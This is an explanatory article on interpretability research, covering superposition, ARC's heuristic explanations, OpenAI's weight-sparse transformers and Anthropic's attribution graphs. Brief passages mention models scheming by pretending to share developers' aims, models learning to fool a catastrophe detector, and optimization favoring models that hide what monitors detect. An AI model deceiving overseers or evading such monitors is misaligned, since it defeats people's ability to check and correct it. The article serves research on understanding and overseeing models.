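# Scalable interpretability and whether people must be able to understand its explanations

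## What an explanation of a neural network is, and who reads it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Developers choose a network's design and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers and repeat or alter any step of its arithmetic, but the numbers alone do not show why it answers as it does. Some researchers look for an explanation that a person can follow. Others train a second model to describe the network, write explanations for a program to process, or use the network's internals without explaining them.

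### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeating two operations. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, which are numbers learned during training, so that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Then it applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the numbers it computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input. One round of the two operations is a layer, and each position in a layer's list is a neuron.

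The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on explanations meant for programs, has built a complete example with ten weights, all of them +1 or −1. The network in ARC's *AlgZoo* receives two numbers, one after the other, and has to identify the smaller. When the inputs are 3 and then 5, its two neurons and two output scores are calculated as follows.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
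|---|---|---|
| The first number, 3, arrives | ReLU(3) and ReLU(−3) | 3 and 0 |
| The second number, 5, arrives | ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) and ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) | 2 and 0 |
| Output scores | 2 − 0 and −2 + 0 | 2 and −2 |

The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number. For any inputs a and b, the two scores are b − a and a − b, so the first score is higher exactly when a is the smaller number.

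This network takes its input piece by piece and reuses the same weights for each piece. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, takes the whole input at once and has separate weights for each layer. MLPs are also one of the two main components of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of activations for each token. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and MLP layers transform the information within each list. The transformer uses the final activations to compute a score for every token that could come next.

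### Features and superposition

In networks too large for this kind of algebra, researchers usually describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The network often represents it as a direction in its activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers also call the direction itself a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this usage confuses what a network represents with the part of the network that represents it.

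A feature need not be a human concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features that way but rejected the definition. If the protein-folding system AlphaFold learned some chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold, that ought to count as a feature, even though people might not understand it at first. They preferred to define a feature as any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

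Real networks may have to represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this by letting features share neurons and overlap, which is known as superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that have to represent mixtures of red, green and blue. Each color gets a direction in the plane, pointing to one corner of a triangle, with red at (1, 0), green at about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at about (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron stands for a single color, and some different mixtures land on the same point. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, lands on (0.33, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue cancel part of the red. This doesn't happen if every mixture contains at most two of the three colors. Superposition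 therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one time.

Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn in training to store more features than they had dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

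Researchers dispute how much of this happens in large language models. For several years they thought superposition was why single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. To undo the overlap, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. Recent work has partly restored the case for studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers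 misread their best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, though the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations.

None of this contradicts the toy experiments, which showed only that superposition can arise. But a human reader can start with the network's own parts only if its neurons are legible. Otherwise, someone has to train a second model first, and the explanation then describes an approximation of the network.

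### Explaining and predicting

Someone could try the ten-weight network on ten thousand pairs of numbers, find no mistakes and predict that the next answer will be right. The algebra supports the same prediction and also shows why the answer should be right. Here, an explanation means a derivation of the network's behavior from its structure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a model known only by its track record to an oracle, which people believe because it has been right before. A derivation also helps people change the network. For example, the algebra shows that reversing the signs of the four output weights will make the network point to the larger number.

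ARC's *Competing with sampling* distinguishes strictly between deriving and sampling by imagining an estimation program that may reason only from structure. Suppose a rough structural argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the program then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average near 1, but the program must answer 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is practically zero, because no structural argument connects the inputs it tried to the rest. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC believes this has a short explanation, and the program may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

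### Faithful, complete, understandable

People often conflate three questions about an explanation of a neural network: whether it is faithful, whether it is complete, and whether a person can understand it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. The explanation "The network sorts the two numbers and reports where the lower one stood" correctly predicts every answer of the ten-weight network, but the network does no sorting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation behaviorally faithful, which is the weak version of faithfulness. They reserve "explanatory faithfulness", the strong version, for explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's own.

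A complete explanation covers everything in the network that contributes to the behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to separate completeness from faithfulness. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out one behavior. In the thought experiment, a network contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, and an OR operation combines their results. A researcher who finds only one of them can describe it correctly and predict every output. But the network behaves the same when the researcher switches that circuit off, which the explanation gave no reason to expect.

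Wang and colleagues had run into the same trouble with a real model. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. Adding the backups brought the circuit to 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. But a deliberate search found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap almost as large as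 the original preference. A person can follow this explanation, and it reproduces most of the behavior, but it still leaves out something in the model.

Understandability varies independently of the other two properties. A printout of all the weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, is complete and accurate, but nobody would understand the network better after reading it. A sentence about what a neuron detects can be clear but false. Making an explanation shorter is not enough to make it understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, but they note that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. Sometimes there is also little to compress. For a network that has merely memorized facts, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation, provided that no other explanation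 makes the behavior less surprising overall.

### The possible readers

The best explanation depends on who will use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this about people, who bring different concepts and purposes to the same network, but it applies more strongly when the reader is a machine.

A person needs an explanation with few parts, in familiar terms, while another model can read far more material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude select neurons from passages that activate them and from automatically generated descriptions. People can still check a sample of these descriptions because they are in ordinary language. The danger is confabulation, a false but plausible statement in a generated explanation, which may mislead a model as easily as it would a person.

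A proof checker accepts an explanation only if every step follows from the ones before, however plausible the explanation sounds. ARC considers this standard unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behavior. ARC would rather write for an estimation program, which takes in a heuristic explanation, a formal account that supports an estimate without proving it. The program assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that one digit in ten is a zero, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, and anyone who found a pattern would revise it.

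Some uses of a network's internals don't require anyone to read an explanation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from activations, and a steering vector is a direction that engineers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does. Shone and Dunlap tried ordinary neurons for both purposes. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. A detector can work well even if nobody knows how the model produces the flagged text.

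### Partial human understanding and full algorithmic understanding

ARC aims for a full, algorithmic understanding of neural networks, whereas it sees almost all other interpretability research as aiming for a partial, human understanding. The explanation ARC wants would be written in a formal language, could be as large as the network, and might be just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to work out, for example, how often the network will produce a catastrophic output.

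ARC gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in 10^18. Random testing would need around 10^18 runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, using about three million runs in total.

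A person can follow that example, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complex for anyone to follow in full. Its test of an explanation therefore doesn't require anyone to read it. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same computing time. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a suitable explanation always makes this possible. People must still trust that the algorithm answers the right question. In ARC's scheme, a separate detector determines what counts as catastrophic, and a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

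### What "scalable" means

A scalable method keeps working, and remains practical, as models gain parameters, abilities and concepts that people lack. A good result on one model is weak evidence that a method scales. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and concisely describable, but its sparsity figures come from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number grows less in other families, only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite. Even if every neuron had one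 clear meaning, a person explaining the largest Gemma 3 model's prediction on a single token would have to combine hundreds of thousands of meanings.

Explanations have so far been hard to find even when they are written for a program. The largest network in AlgZoo that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and in August 2026 *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably challenging. But ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computation to find as the network took to train, and no team of human readers could do that much work for a large model. A person also might not understand an unfamiliar feature, like the imagined chemical structure in AlphaFold, even if it occupied a single neuron, while an estimation program would not need to translate it into anything a person knows.

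## A transformer trained to have circuits people can follow

Researchers found the first detailed circuits in language models slowly and by hand, in models that nobody had designed to be legible. To learn how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John", Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. One head at a time, they replaced an attention head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with other names. They kept the heads that changed the answer, then searched for the heads that influenced those. Besides faithfulness and completeness, they tested minimality, which requires that a circuit contain nothing irrelevant to the behavior. Every head passed, though some accounted for little more than 1 percent of the model's preference for the right name. The explanation was still coarse, because each of its 26 parts is a whole attention head with 64 channels. Two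 of those heads reduce the preference for the right name, and the researchers could only guess why. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model fails the task without them.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model rather than the method of searching for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which each neuron has only a few connections, and looked for circuits in those models.

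### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and the model can spread one concept over many of them. To limit this, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix after every training update and set the rest to zero. They start with no forced zeros and gradually increase the share, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. A weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, and every neuron keeps at least four connections on each side so that fewer neurons stop activating altogether. They also keep only the largest quarter of activations at each stage of the computation.

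A transformer keeps a running list of activations for each token. Each position in that list is a channel, and neurons and attention heads read from channels and write to them through their weights. If a model spread one concept over fifty channels, every neuron that used the concept would need fifty connections, so a model with few connections does better to give the concept a single channel. That should make its circuits easier to follow. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the lead researcher, adds that sparse weights rule out interference weights, which are accidental connections between features that look useful but aren't.

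Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, count about 416 million weights in a transformer of that depth and width, so keeping one in a thousand would leave roughly 400,000. Two OpenAI models wrote the Python code used as training data, some of which was deliberately simple and repetitive.

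### Cutting out a circuit and measuring it

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, the answer depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers put a switch on every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the input. A separate round of training then adjusts only the switches, with a penalty for errors on the task and another for each node left on. They keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

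Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. A model's score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across the 20 tasks. They concede that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, so they also read three circuits themselves. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of work.

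### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, no matter how many words are in between. The circuit for matching the quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses one attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of those that match best.

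| Part of the circuit | What it does |
|---|---|
| A neuron in the first MLP | Is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark |
| Another neuron in the same MLP | Is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one |
| The head's key channel | Reads the first neuron, and so marks where the string opened |
| The head's value channel | Reads the other neuron, and so carries the type of mark |

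At the end of the string, the query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark, which has a high key, rather than to the words after it. The head then copies the type of quotation mark to the current position. A positive result raises the score of the double mark, and a negative result raises the score of the single one.

The researchers checked the claim about the constant query on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did. They also counted 41 edges between these four parts and the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, they are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without a task to prune it by. Some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning on the rest of the training data.

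The circuit for closing lists is a better test of understanding because people can use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model must output one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. One attention channel responds to open brackets, and its head averages that response over all the tokens so far. A later head applies a threshold to that average. Suppose the response is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list reaches forty tokens without another bracket, its average drops to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

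The unpruned model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. Unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list cause the opposite error. Wang and colleagues had also used their circuit to write misleading sentences, on which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time. But they admitted that someone could have found those sentences without the circuit.

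Tracing the list circuit would be much harder without a task to start from. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does the task about sets and strings. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

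### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. The circuits were sufficient, because they still did their tasks when the researchers froze every other node at its average over all the training data. They were also necessary, because freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. These averages remove more information than the averages over similar sentences that Wang and colleagues used, so this is a somewhat harder test.

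When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because training can select from more possible connections. This suggests a way to scale up, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits small beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

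Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics chips multiply matrices in solid blocks, which scattered zeros break up. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in its block hardware, but only about 60 trillion in the general circuits that could skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

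### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is a fairly weak test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, in which a researcher replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random input and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, performance should not drop. Gao and colleagues' circuits do not fully meet this standard.

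*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) raises a more serious problem, that these circuits may not reflect how the model works. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. He then pruned one for a nonsense task, in which "when rita went to the woods," must continue with "when" and the same sentence about a man must continue with "is". About 30 nodes were enough to do the nonsense task with over 95 percent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10.

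Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second person. The full model doesn't rely on this shortcut, since it is right 81 percent of the time when both people have the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that rely on it and fail on same-gender sentences.

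This may happen because pruning can remove a set of nodes whose errors cancel out. In the comments, a researcher who had seen the same thing with a different method proposed letting an adversary switch some of the discarded nodes back on, choosing those that do the most harm. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning, not against sparse training. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero, and suspects that using their averages instead would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. A small circuit with a good score may still not be what the model uses. The list circuit has stronger support because predictions based on it held in the full model, on inputs not used for pruning.

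### Reading single weights

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may matter for many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally handles. They set the weight to zero, recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and gave them to a language model, which proposed 100 short rules in Python.

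They scored a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If L is the normal loss, D the increase in loss when the weight is removed everywhere, and R the loss when it is restored only at the rule's positions, the rule recovers 1 − (R − L)/D of the weight's effect. A rule is good if it recovers at least 75 percent, restoring the weight at all other positions recovers at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues matters only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Restoring it there recovered all of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

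In the strictest count, a rule counted as good only if it held up on ten fresh samples of text. Of the nonzero MLP weights sampled, 15 percent had a good rule in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent did in Drori's sparse model. The rates were 1.5 percent for Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, a small open model. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a good rule.

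Training with sparse weights clearly makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the surviving weights still have no short description. Some may have a meaning these rules cannot express, because the rules use only nearby tokens. The percentages also vary by up to 30 points on the looser counts depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can still correct a higher-level description. For example, one neuron appears to detect numbers, but its nine input weights handle different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

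### Bridges to ordinary models

The models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which convert the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and back before every attention layer and every MLP. During training, they ran hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and they adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids' predictions resembled the dense model's.

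The published results cover two edits to a four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of mark, set it to the value for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The second edit concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, and it worked less well. Both edits show that the bridge can transfer a concept from the sparse model to the dense one, but not that the dense model handles the concept with the same circuit.

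Some evidence suggests that dense and sparse models work alike, since both predict the same tokens poorly. But comparing their circuits directly is tricky. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the circuits they extracted. A dense model and a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero seemed to share many attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and when they broke the ties at random instead of in a fixed order, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

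Later work has looked for ways to find sparse circuits with less compute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take an existing dense model and approximate its weight matrices, each by the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two sparse matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can switch it on and off like a node in a sparse model. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which required some further training, and a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits needed fewer edges than those from competing methods to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. However, they mainly measured accuracy and edge counts, which don't establish that a person can name the units.

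In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. In their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. They extracted circuits for 15 predictions, and the median circuit needed 12 neurons. Across their models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. If that ratio held for large models, sparse activations would be practical, but nobody has tested it beyond very small ones.

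### Gao's case for full understanding

The expense makes more sense given Gao's goal of understanding networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that researchers should still pursue this goal, even though some have turned to methods with quicker practical benefits. Gao presents this as a personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Part of the argument is that some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart by its behavior, such as whether it is scheming (only pretending to share its developers' aims). Gao compares studying behavior to debugging a program by printing occasional values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead. A debugger that shows what the program is doing at each step often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

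Gao's other reason is that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it. A method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning. A commenter who agrees adds that practical methods give developers a signal to optimize against, which favors models that hide what the signal detects. An understanding of the mechanism might hold up better under that optimization.

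Gao also answers the complaint that nobody can measure progress toward such a distant goal. Researchers can replace activations with what an explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao thinks they leave plenty of room to measure improvement. Gao thinks good measures could lead to an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, and that studying it would help with GPT-2. The paper's longer-term hope is for interpretable models as capable as GPT-3. Researchers could then look for the recurring circuit patterns from those models in frontier models. Critics reply that no person could hold all the detail of a capable model in mind.

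### Parts that people can name

This program assumes that a capable model can consist of parts that people can name. Gao and colleagues see exceptions even in their small models. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they respond, so a name such as "inside a list" doesn't fully describe them. For instance, the channel that records list depth takes different values outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Wider models might separate the concepts that share nodes, but a small amount of overlap might be the better solution for any network.

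In a comment on Gao's announcement of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. At larger scale, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behavior to be extremely large and complicated, which would be a problem even if every part had a clear meaning. They think people may need automated tools to make sense of these circuits. A person using such tools would be reading a machine's account of the circuit. Gao and colleagues also allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more efficient sparse training would not help.

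Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding a model's parts, and doubts that models need special training to be interpretable. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret in later versions with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. If large language models are similar, researchers could identify what their parts do without sparse training. They would still have to follow the dense connections between those parts, and inneratom-ai's counts suggest this gets harder as models grow.

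## Features and attribution graphs in a production language model

Researchers at Anthropic trained a second, more legible model to imitate part of an ordinary dense model, rather than changing the model itself as Gao and colleagues did. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model then in everyday use. The method explains one output token at a time by producing an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

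### Learning a dictionary of features

The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic (2023) adopted as an alternative to studying single neurons. An encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, h = ReLU(Wx + b), most of which are zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

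loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in h)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and λ is 0.1. A dictionary with one direction for each coordinate reproduces them exactly with strengths of 2 and 1, so the loss is 0.3. If the dictionary also has a direction pointing at (2, 1), one feature with a strength of about 2.24 is enough, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Training therefore favors a separate feature for any combination that comes up often, even if the language model builds it from simpler parts.

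A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

ŷ(m) = W(1→m)·a(1) + W(2→m)·a(2) + … + W(m→m)·a(m)

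The loss again adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error summed over all layers. This penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it mainly discourages having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

### A stand-in for the MLPs

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or gave a probability above 80 percent.

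Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how the normalization layers rescale the activations, and hold those values fixed. At every layer and token, they then add a term that corrects the transcoder's error. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but the corrections guarantee this, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

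Holding attention fixed makes one feature's influence on another a simple product of the first feature's strength and the weight of the connection between them. If the strength is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow between the two features has a value of 2. The values of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. If an MLP's true output in some direction is 10 and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. It has arrows going out but none coming in, so anyone tracing the computation backward has to stop there.

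### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along every path. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of that influence and then prunes the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in five hundred.

Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure what is lost. The score is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from identified features or the words of the prompt. When the model was prompted for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58.

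People label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it and the words it makes more likely, and they group features that play the same role. In another acronym example, the model has to continue "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat them as one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could handle every case they needed.

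### A rhyme chosen in advance

When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. The researchers had expected to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers.

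In the attribution graph, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also had some influence on the earlier word "like", which suggests that the model was building a sentence that could end in "rabbit".

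Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. They then tried to insert a new final word in 25 poems and succeeded 70 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that the model plans at least some of its rhymes, because changing the model at one point changed a specific word several tokens later. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may plan only some of the time.

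### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from that quarter. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that each circuit takes a few hours of human work, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

The Haiku transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP outputs still had a normalized error of 21.7 percent. Such errors matter more for long chains of reasoning, because one error node can break a chain. In an example from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80, but only 61 percent of the influence went from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node.

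Even when the reconstruction is good, a graph also can't show why information moved from one token to another, because attention is held fixed. If an earlier sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and the text later reaches "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again, but not how an attention head found the word that had followed "Aunt". Anthropic's later paper *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by attributing each attention score to pairs of features.

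The graphs also show only active features, even when an answer depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the declining features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

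The researchers also tested whether the graph's arrows predict effects in the original model. When they removed a feature, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. An addition problem shows the limits of such tests. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

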